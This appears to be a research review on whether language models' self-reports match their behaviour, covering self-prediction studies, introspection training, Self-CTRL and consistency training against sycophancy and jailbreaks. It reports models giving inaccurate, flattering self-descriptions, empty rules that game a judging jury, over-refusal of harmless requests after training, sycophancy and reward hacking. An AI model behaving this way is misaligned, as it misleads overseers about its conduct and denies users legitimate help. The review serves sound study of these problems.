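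This would be unsurprising if all the models behaved alike, since no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. On a test of academic knowledge, where the models mostly did worse on the same subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to each model. On tests of whether an airline's customer-service agent breaks the company's rules, the figure was about 97%. But those tests had only seven conditions each, and the models had to predict a long interaction from its opening, which would be difficult even with good self-knowledge.

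The discrimination test is more informative because models differed a good deal in their biases and had all the information relevant to each decision. In this test, models make yes/no decisions about matters such as loans and parole as the applicant's age, race and gender vary. Even here, the average correlation was 0.26, both when models predicted their own decisions and when they predicted those of AI agents in general.

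The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave more favourable rates. When the behaviour was harmful, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was still 9 points when they could see the exact questions. On the test of academic knowledge, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher.

Part of this may come from how models interpret the question. Blandfort and Pawar read the answers that changed most and found that a model asked what it would do often stated a policy, such as "I would not", and gave a rate of zero, but estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give way to a user in any subject, although it did. Such an answer may describe how the assistant is supposed to behave, but it is a poor forecast. They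 recommend asking about AI agents in general or measuring a similar model.

The larger models did not clearly do better. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their direct self-reports were only 0.02 better than those of smaller models, though the confidence interval includes an improvement of 0.17. The study also cannot show whether models behaved differently because they recognized they were being tested.

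After the researchers accounted for how other models behaved, predictions based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with a model's own behaviour. This could reflect a little knowledge of the model's own tendencies, or a better understanding of the questions than the other models' behaviour captured.

### Questionnaires about behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* is mostly about whether a model can predict when it will misbehave. A user choosing between models may care more about whether a model that describes itself as cautious behaves more cautiously than the others. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

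Earlier studies had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, so a poor match between answers and behaviour might have meant only that human traits don't suit models. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things assistants do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, always in a new conversation. Their answers formed five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

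Contreras then collected five responses from each model to each of 20 ordinary user prompts. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these responses on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

| Trait | Correlation between self-reports and human ratings |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 |
| Deference | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 |
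| Average | 0.09 |

The human ratings were noisy, but not noisy enough to explain these results. Their average correlation with the language models' ratings was 0.51, so both captured some of the same differences. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five, yet they correlated slightly negatively with the models' descriptions of themselves. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded.

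Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings, but with only 25 models, the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. The correlation is also with people's impressions of unnecessary elaboration, not with the number of words a model wrote.

Twenty everyday prompts can't cover all of a model's behaviour, and they may have given the models few occasions to refuse. A model's description of its caution could be more accurate for risky requests. Still, the result shows that the description poorly predicts how guarded people will find the model in ordinary use.

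A developer who checked self-reports only against language models' ratings might miss part of this problem. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The self-reports in both studies were highly repeatable. In Contreras's study, scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher, and in *Strangers to Themselves* the equivalent figures were between 0.8 and 0.95. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to check a self-report. Asking a second model is also a poor check, because models tend to describe themselves in similar ways. A description can pass both checks and still reveal almost nothing specific to the model that gave it.

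Contreras asked models about some of the same tendencies in two ways, with direct statements such as "I tend to..." and with short scenarios in which the model chose what to do. The two methods ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. So the models' general descriptions of themselves did not match the choices they said they would make, even before anyone measured their behaviour.

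### Training a model on its own record

Since ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-reports, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four open models on records of their own behaviour.

The researchers used questions about whether a model would endorse various views or actions. For some questions "yes" meant endorsing the behaviour, and for others "no" did. They measured how much more often each model endorsed a behaviour when that required answering "yes" rather than "no". This difference varied a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants would not be enough to predict it for a given model. They then trained each model to predict its own rate of "yes" answers from a few example questions, and tested it on 40 new categories.

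| Model | Before training: correlation with its behaviour | After training: correlation with its new behaviour | After training: correlation with its old behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

All four models became better at predicting their own answers. Three were already fairly good at it before training, which is hard to reconcile with the study's main result. One possible reason is that the example questions let a model answer them privately and report the result, so a tendency to say yes would appear in both its answers and its predictions.

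The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict, so a record of a model's behaviour can become out of date as the model learns it. After training, Qwen's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The paper makes this point about Llama, but its table seems to show the opposite. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train the model again, but this could change the behaviour again. The process would settle only if the changes became small, as they nearly did for Gemma after one round.

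The improvement did not carry over reliably to the original nine evaluations. The correlation for Gemma's direct self-reports on the discrimination test rose from 0 to 0.41, but training had also made its decisions more like those of other models and so easier for anyone to predict. Allowing for this, the gain was about 0.29. Its self-reports on sycophancy got worse.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained models to predict features of their response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new categories of prompts rose from 46% to 74%. But on the original evaluations, where it had to predict how often it would do something, its average correlation rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

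They suggest that a model starts to compute its response as it reads a prompt, so training only has to teach it to report information that is already present. The model does not compute its rate of sycophancy across hundreds of conversations in this way, so it would have to memorize that rate as a separate fact. They propose testing this hypothesis by searching a model's internal activity for information about its own rates.

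## Experiments that train self-reports and behaviour to match

Several other groups have trained models to describe themselves more accurately. They first train the model on self-reports that can be checked, such as predictions of how it will answer a question, and then test whether the skill carries over to other self-reports.

### Questions with known answers

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) proposed this kind of training as a way to investigate whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally. A developer would first train a model on questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it can take images as input, whether it knows the answer to a given question, and which part of the prompt most influenced its answer. The developer would hold back whole categories of these questions from training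 to test whether the model had learned to describe itself in general. If it had, the developer would ask it questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether it feels pain.

A model might answer many of the training questions without introspection, by using what it had read about itself or by writing out solutions to a few maths problems and judging its skill from those. Perez and Long therefore suggest removing texts that describe the model and limiting how much it can write before answering. They also propose training a comparison model on similar questions that aren't about itself, such as "What is the average accuracy on SAT math questions?" instead of "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?" If the model trained on questions about itself is more likely than the comparison model to claim that it feels pain, the difference is meant to measure what introspection adds.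 But thousands of questions addressed to "you" might also cause this difference by teaching the model to talk as if it had an inner life.

Perez and Long treat consistency as a minimum requirement for using self-reports as evidence, but an inconsistent model may still have feelings. Their example is a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" but may well feel pain.

They ran no experiments, and their plan depends on a large generalization from questions that can be checked to questions that can't. Later studies have tested much smaller generalizations.

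### Predicting a response without giving it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own responses. For example, they might ask a model for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out the response first.

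After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples, its accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

To test whether the models were using special knowledge of themselves, Binder and colleagues also trained each model on the other's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

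| Model whose responses were predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of data can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

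In another experiment, they fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of predictions. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. Where its responses had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorized facts about its earlier behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its response internally and then identifies the feature it was asked about. This would explain why training failed when the response was long. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character.

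In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) object that a model may predict itself better than another model can because the two models differ, not because it introspects. A model inclined to write "Fuji" may also predict "Fuji" when asked what anyone else would write. A fairer comparison would use a closely related model with nearly the same inclinations. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Song and colleagues found that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-prediction on judgments about language. The same paper cites a result in favour of self-knowledge from Belinda Li and colleagues, who found that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model, though the objection may apply to that result too.

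The skill also generalised little beyond the training tasks. Binder and colleagues tested their trained models on a broad set of questions about what models know about themselves and their situation, and saw consistent improvement only on a task much like those in training. They also trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar's later fine-tuning was similarly limited, improving predictions of single responses but not of how often a model would misbehave. These results are discouraging for Perez and Long's plan, which needs a much larger generalisation, from questions such as what the second character of a response will be to questions about pain.

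### Admitting a likely mistake

Binder and colleagues concede that having a model predict the second character of its response has no practical use, since anyone who wants to know can run the prompt. Predicting whether the answer will be right would be more useful, because the user often can't check.

Perez and Long were inspired by a 2022 study in which Lin and colleagues trained a model to state in words how likely its answer was to be correct. Binder and colleagues review this and later work, and report some evidence that such training still helps when the questions change. But a model could succeed by detecting that a question is obscure, which another model could also do, so success alone does not show self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues cite one study, by Kadavath and colleagues, that compared models' predictions about their own answers with another model's predictions. The results,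 for models about as capable as GPT-3, were mixed but generally favoured self-knowledge.

Someone who only wants a warning doesn't need to know which explanation is right. It matters more to a developer who hopes that a model trained to admit ignorance will also admit to things that can't be inferred from the question, such as a hidden aim.

### Reporting what drives a decision

Even a perfect prediction of a response doesn't explain why the model gave it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how much weight they give different considerations when making a choice.

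They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes. The decision-maker prefers the option with the higher score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the condos are otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 8 = 32, so he prefers the first.

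Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without stating the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from new choices. In separate conversations, they asked each model to imagine making such a choice and report its weights. Finally, they trained the models on correct reports for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half.

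| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New decision-makers, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New decision-makers, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Common sense can't explain the results in the second row, because the weights were random and the original models could hardly guess them. The third row shows that training on some self-reports improves others of the same kind. For comparison, the highest correlation researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

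The last two rows are closer to what a developer would want, because nobody had taught the models what these decision-makers prefer. When GPT-4o chose a cereal for Jean Valjean, it relied on its own assumptions about him. But common sense may play a larger part here. If the model assumes that Jean Valjean wants what most people want in a cereal, another model could guess the same weights, and training on reports may have taught the models to express such guesses more accurately as numbers. Testing another model's guesses, as Binder and colleagues did, would help to settle this.

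Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices might have trained the models to give matching reports without linking those reports to the process that makes the choices.

### Accurate reports that nobody trained

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau looked for that link by repeating the experiment on open models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained the models only on choices, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 also became good at reporting its preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the assigned weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

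Training a model to choose well doesn't reliably teach it to report its preferences accurately. Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen 3, and all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions became negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain. Some training runs of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 produced accurate reports, while others produced poor reports despite equally good choices.

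The difference seems to depend on where a model stores its preferences. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, and the later, accurate version of Qwen stored its preferences five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only the later layers didn't help. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the model that put information into words to use it.

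They then tried to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones without reading the reports. They used the two versions of Qwen as starting points and trained a small set of extra weights on each, for one new decision-maker at a time. This produced 32 matched pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to its choices, and how much to its reports. This gives two lists of numbers, which they compared by cosine similarity:

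$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\lVert a_{\text{choice}} \rVert\, \lVert a_{\text{report}} \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. As a check, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well this reproduced the model's behaviour on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to reproduce it.

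This is some of the best evidence so far that a self-report can come from the process it describes. It can't yet certify a particular model, because the two groups overlap. Also, every accurate model was built on the later version of Qwen and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so anything else that changed between versions could have produced the difference. When Atkinson and colleagues compared the earlier version's reports for 100 decision-makers, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only 0.20 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

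### Rewarding a match instead of a correct answer

To train a model on correct self-reports, somebody first has to work out what they are. *Self-CTRL*, the method that Pres and colleagues introduced with the example of Llama's broken rule about discrimination, rewards a model when its self-report and its behaviour match. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model how it behaves in some class of situations, and sample a self-report.
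2. In a separate conversation, give it a case from that class, and sample its behaviour.
3. Score how well the self-report predicts or fits the behaviour.
4. Update the self-report, the behaviour or both to raise the score.

The updates use a form of GRPO, the method that reinforces answers scoring above their group's average. In explanation training, the model produces several candidate self-reports, and each is scored against its most probable behaviour. In behaviour training, it produces several candidate responses, and each is scored against its most probable self-report. A weight λ combines the two losses:

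$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives pure explanation training, and setting it to 1 gives pure behaviour training. Pres and colleagues also tested an equal mix.

Self-CTRL judges a self-report by whether it helps someone else predict the model. An accurate statement that the model refuses any request containing the word "bomb" would count as a good explanation of a bad policy. Related work by Hase and Potts (2026), *Counterfactual simulation training for chain-of-thought faithfulness*, judges the reasoning a model gives for an individual answer by whether it predicts the model's answers when the input changes. Self-CTRL applies this standard to general descriptions of behaviour, and it can also change the behaviour.

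### Coins

The first test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. Pres and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce sequences of flips for all 100. They also trained it to state the probability for 50 of the coins, but not for the other 50.

They then used explanation training on 40 of those 50 coins, scoring each stated probability p by how well it predicted the model's own flips. For h heads and t tails, the score is

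$$\phi = \frac{h \ln p + t \ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, stating a probability of 0.5 for heads scores −0.69, 0.7 scores −0.61 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The average of these scores is −0.69, so training reinforces 0.7, discourages 0.9 and leaves 0.5 almost unchanged, without using the coin's true probability.

R² measures the fit between stated probabilities and actual flips. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than stating the average for every coin, and a negative score is worse than that. On the 40 training coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65. On the ten coins left out of this training, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had directly learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten.

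Rewarding a match therefore worked about as well as supplying the answers, at least when the researchers tested it on new coins. This comparison is imprecise because it rests on ten coins and a single training run. The model also started with 50 labelled coins to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to describe itself without any correct examples.

### Rules about refusing

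The second test used requests designed to probe safety rules. Pres and colleagues sorted them into ten categories, such as privacy, hate speech and human control over AI. For each category, they asked Llama to state in two or three sentences what it would and wouldn't write, and under what conditions. Training used 756 requests from eight of the categories and took about a day on one graphics processor.

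The researchers had the original Llama judge whether each response fit a rule written in ordinary language, because no formula can check this. Llama judged each response eight times, with different instructions each time. Four sets of instructions favoured a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four rejected one. The score was the average probability of a "yes" answer. The eight judgements should differ more for a vague rule, such as "I aim to be respectful", than for a precise one.

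| | Untrained | Explanation training | Mixed | Behaviour training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when its rule implied that it would | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Predictive value of its rule (at most 1) | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.66 | −0.29 |
| HarmBench failures | 15.0% | Below 15% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Refused harmless requests | 1% or 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

For the first row, Gemini 2.5 Flash read Llama's rule and wrote new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Untrained Llama refused 36% of them. After explanation training, it refused 92% and still complied with 99% of the requests that its rule implied it would accept.

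Part of this improvement may come from narrower rules. After explanation training, Llama's privacy rule prohibited instructions for identity theft, and Gemini wrote a test request for ways to obtain a stranger's Social Security number. Many models would refuse that request. Gemini had instructions to write borderline requests, but what counted as borderline depended on the rule.

The second row avoids this problem because Gemini wrote those 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules. It then predicted whether Llama would refuse each one, with and without reading Llama's rule. If A is Gemini's accuracy, the predictive value of the rule is

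$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Without the rule, Gemini predicted the untrained model's behaviour correctly 73.0% of the time. A value of −0.09 implies that reading the rule lowered this to about 71%. After explanation training, reading the rule raised Gemini's accuracy from 73.2% to about 95%. This large gain is better evidence than the first row that the self-reports had become useful. But if Llama complied with most of these requests, a narrow rule could have helped just by leading Gemini to predict "comply" more often.

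### What behaviour training costs

After behaviour training, Llama complied with 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, down from 15.0%. But its refusal rate for harmless requests from real conversations rose to 10%. The paper gives the starting rate as 1% when describing this increase, and elsewhere implies it was 3%.

One of the paper's examples illustrates this drawback. A user writing a story asked for clever but harsh comebacks that a bullied schoolgirl could use. The behaviour-trained model refused because the comebacks would promote aggression, "even in fictional contexts". The model with mixed training wrote a scene in which the girl stands up to the bully without insulting her.

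Behaviour training also left Llama's rules less useful for prediction. Gemini correctly predicted the behaviour-trained model's behaviour 78.5% of the time without reading its rule, but only about 72% of the time with it. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules were vague, and that changing the behaviour to satisfy a vague rule mostly makes it more conventional. Another model can then predict the behaviour fairly well by assuming it is that of any cautious assistant, and reading the rule makes those predictions less accurate.

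It's also unclear how much the rules contributed. The researchers trained another version of Llama to produce responses it would endorse, without showing the judge any stated rule. This version did slightly better than the behaviour-trained one on the test in the first row. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having a model judge its own responses, whether or not it has described them first.

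Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, stayed within about two points of the original 62%. With only 200 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 7 points, so the test would catch a collapse in ability but could easily miss a moderate decline.

### Empty ways to be consistent

When Pres and colleagues rewarded only a match between self-reports and behaviour, models often ended up reporting the same principle, "be safe", in every situation. This might be true by the model's own standard of safety, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

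To counter this, they grouped the requests into categories that overlapped less, so that a single principle wouldn't fit them all. They also asked for concrete conditions instead of general principles, and used the jury because a single judge might accept a generous reading of a vague rule.

They also foresaw that a model could claim to refuse everything and then do so. To prevent this, they mixed ordinary instruction-following examples into any training that changed behaviour, and they added a second reward for engaging with the request unless the stated rule called for a refusal:

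$$r = r_{\text{jury}} + 0.4\, r_{\text{engage}}$$

Suppose the jury scores both a helpful answer and an unnecessary refusal 0.9. If the answer gets the full engagement reward of 0.4 and the refusal gets none, the answer wins by 1.3 to 0.9. But if the jury scores the answer 0.4 for fitting the rule badly, its total is 0.8 and the refusal wins. The extra reward therefore discourages blanket refusal but still allows some unnecessary refusals, which is consistent with the rise to 10%.

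These measures did not prevent another empty solution. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant "ultimate control" over which projects to prioritize. Llama originally wrote the policy. Its rule for requests about human control over AI concerned other matters, and the jury scored the pair 0. After explanation training, Llama still wrote the policy, but its rule for the same category now prohibited instructions for hacking credit card systems, methods of suicide and instructions for physical harm. All eight jurors accepted the match.

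The new rule is a strange description of how a model handles questions about human control over AI, though it isn't false, and a careful reader might infer from what it leaves out that the model would write such a policy. The jurors had instructions to reject any rule irrelevant to the request, and this one may have passed because its opening words mentioned the right topic.

The scoring method encourages this. A stated probability has to predict the coin flips, but a response only has to comply with its rule, and almost any response complies with a ban on something unrelated. Pres and colleagues had tried asking the small model they used as a judge how likely a response was under the rule, but its scores were too similar to train on. They consider the switch to scoring compliance their biggest limitation.

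A related weakness appeared with Qwen3-8B, which complied with nearly every training request, so its behaviour could hardly contradict any rule about what it refused. Vague and precise rules earned similar scores, and explanation training made the model's rules only slightly more useful for prediction. Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests close to the line between refusing and complying, so that the model refuses some and complies with others. They left this for future work, so nobody yet knows how well it would prevent empty rules. A developer would also need to know roughly where the line is before the model has described it.

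### When training creates what the model reports

When a model's self-reports about refusals are trained to match its behaviour, a developer can choose which of the two to change and check which one changed. When the self-reports are about inner states, it may be impossible to tell whether training changed the reports or the states. Perez and Long give the example of a romantic chatbot whose users prefer it to say that it has certain preferences. If the developer rewards the chatbot both for pleasing users and for being truthful, it can honestly earn both rewards only by having those preferences. Training the model to report its states accurately could then create the states that the developer wanted to detect.

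Perez and Long point out that some inferences would still hold. If training could have created a preference but not removed it, and the model still denies having it, the denial is evidence that the original model didn't have it either. This works only if the model's truthfulness extends to such claims. Since nobody can check them, the model could earn both rewards by saying what its users want to hear.

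## Experiments on the side effects of rewarding agreement

Self-CTRL's behaviour training increased refusals of harmless requests. Other researchers have trained models to agree with themselves on factual questions, usually without checking whether the answers are true. The side effects depend on which outputs the researchers compare and how the model behaved before training.

### Imitating the answer to a neutral question

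A sycophantic model may answer a question correctly until the user hints at a different answer. Its answer to the neutral question can then serve as the training target for the question with the hint. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) recorded GPT-3.5-Turbo's step-by-step reasoning on neutral questions, then added a hint that the user favoured some option and fine-tuned the model to give the same reasoning. They picked the hinted option at random so that the model would learn to ignore hints instead of avoiding the hinted option.

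The experiments measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when something in the prompt pushed it toward that answer. A control model was trained on its own answers to neutral questions without hints.

| Source of pressure | Original model | Control | Trained to ignore hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
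| The model's own turn already contains a wrong answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| The order of two responses it has to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight sources not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

For "Are you sure?" and for order, the figures are how often the model changed its answer. Training on one kind of pressure helped with several others, but the model still tended to copy bad arguments. Training didn't help with order, perhaps because order adds no text for the model to ignore. The method also can't train on order directly, because two responses always have to be presented in some order.

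After the training, the model also gave coherent reasoning for a wrong answer it had been pushed towards less often. On a set of academic questions, the share of responses that did this fell from 27.2% to 15.1%. These errors are hard to spot because the reasoning is consistent with the answer, so a reader who didn't know the subject could easily accept it.

The model's accuracy on neutral questions fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%, so further fine-tuning probably explains the small drop. Its answers didn't become more stable across rewordings. Chua and colleagues measured the spread of its answers to ten versions of each question by their entropy, which is 0 when all ten agree. The entropy rose from 1.01 to 1.10 bits for both the trained model and the control. These results show no sign of the general habit of consistency that Pres and colleagues hope for.

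Sensitivity to context also declined somewhat. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. Users can have good reason to ask for this, for example when they want an exact copy of a misspelled letter. The score on a standard test of general instruction-following rose slightly, from 8.35 to 8.41, but half of the training examples were ordinary instructions. Without them, the score fell to 8.25.

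### Matching internal activations

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues tested this method on newer models and compared it with one that works on *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They first gave a small Gemma model a question with a wrong suggestion and replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

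*Activation consistency training* teaches the model to produce the neutral activations by itself. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\,\lVert h_{t,l}(x_{\text{hint}}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{neutral}}) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here h is the model's activation at text position t and layer l, and h⁰ is the original model's activation, which stays fixed. Irpan and colleagues compared activations only over the final stretch of text that the two prompts share, because training on every position was unstable.

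| Model | Training | Avoided the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| | Imitating neutral answers | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| | Matching activations | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| | Imitating neutral answers | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| | Matching activations | 86.7% | 87.8% |

Both methods clearly made Gemma less sycophantic without making it less accurate. Gemini was already fairly resistant to sycophancy, and matching activations made no clear difference to that but lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. Imitating answers worked better on Gemini, provided the answers were its own. When Irpan and colleagues trained it on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy fell to 66.4%.

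The two methods seem to work differently inside the model. When a smaller Gemma learned to imitate its neutral answers, its activations for the two prompts moved further apart. So a model can learn to give matching answers without processing the two prompts more similarly.

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. Imitation reduced Gemini's compliance on one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, 73.1% instead of 98.1%. Matching activations had smaller effects, leaving compliance at 52.2% and the share of harmless requests answered at 95.2%. The harmless set had only 105 requests, all chosen to be difficult, and developers would normally add harmless examples to the training. Still, the model seems to have learned to ignore some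 relevant details as well as the disguises.

Training a model to imitate exact wording may also make its responses less varied. Irpan and colleagues suspect this but did not measure it. They noticed that models trained by imitation tended to refuse bluntly, while those trained on activations explained more and sometimes stayed in character while evading the request.

Both methods assume that the model behaves well when the prompt is neutral. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly. They warn that without this filter, the training could make a model consistently unsafe.

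### When the model already misbehaves

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to misbehave in one of four ways:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task, such as by writing code that works only on the known test cases.
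- *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The examples here gave risky financial advice, and the test asked open questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world.
- *Sycophancy* here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The models learned it from about 20 examples in which they confirmed a user's correct answer. In the test, a user might claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.
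- *Reliance on a spurious correlation* means using a clue that only happens to fit the training data. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned "ambiance".

Each misbehaving model then went through one of seven kinds of consistency training, with five random seeds for the smaller models and one for the largest. Two of the seven were bias-augmented consistency training and activation consistency training. In the other five, the model wrote responses to new prompts and then learned to imitate some of those responses.

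| Method | What the model imitates |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The response it finds most probable, out of three |
| Diverse decoding | The response a separate ranking model prefers, out of three generated in different ways |
| Multi-view consistency | Its ordinary answer, if this matches its answer when it reasons step by step or uses a structured format |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of a draft |
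| Self-rewarding | Its response, with its own score from 0 to 5 attached |

Africa and Mani counted how often training made the misbehaviour less common:

| Behaviour | Runs | Share of runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

(These runs add up to 682, but the paper gives a total of 602. The stated total probably counts 80 runs for activation and bias-augmented training together, while the results include 80 of each.)

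The pooled rate for reward hacking combines methods with very different results. Activation and bias-augmented training reduced reward hacking in 39 of 40 runs, while the other five methods together reduced it in 72 of 135 (53%). For sycophancy, the pooled rate is about 25% whether or not those two methods are included.

Those two methods may also have damaged the models. In one of the paper's tables, models trained with them scored 28% and 26% on a test of academic knowledge where guessing gets 25%, compared with about 52% for the other methods. A model that weak would have trouble exploiting a grading scheme. It would also have trouble correcting a user's arithmetic, which could make it look more sycophantic. This explanation is uncertain because the paper's other averages for the same test contradict that table.

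### Why sycophancy might grow

Africa and Mani prove a theorem about methods that draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s shows the fault:

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{fault} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If η never falls as the score rises, the chosen response is at least as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more responses can't reduce that probability. If η never rises with the score, the chosen response is at most as likely to show the fault as a random one, and drawing more responses can't increase that probability. Both results hold because the highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score.

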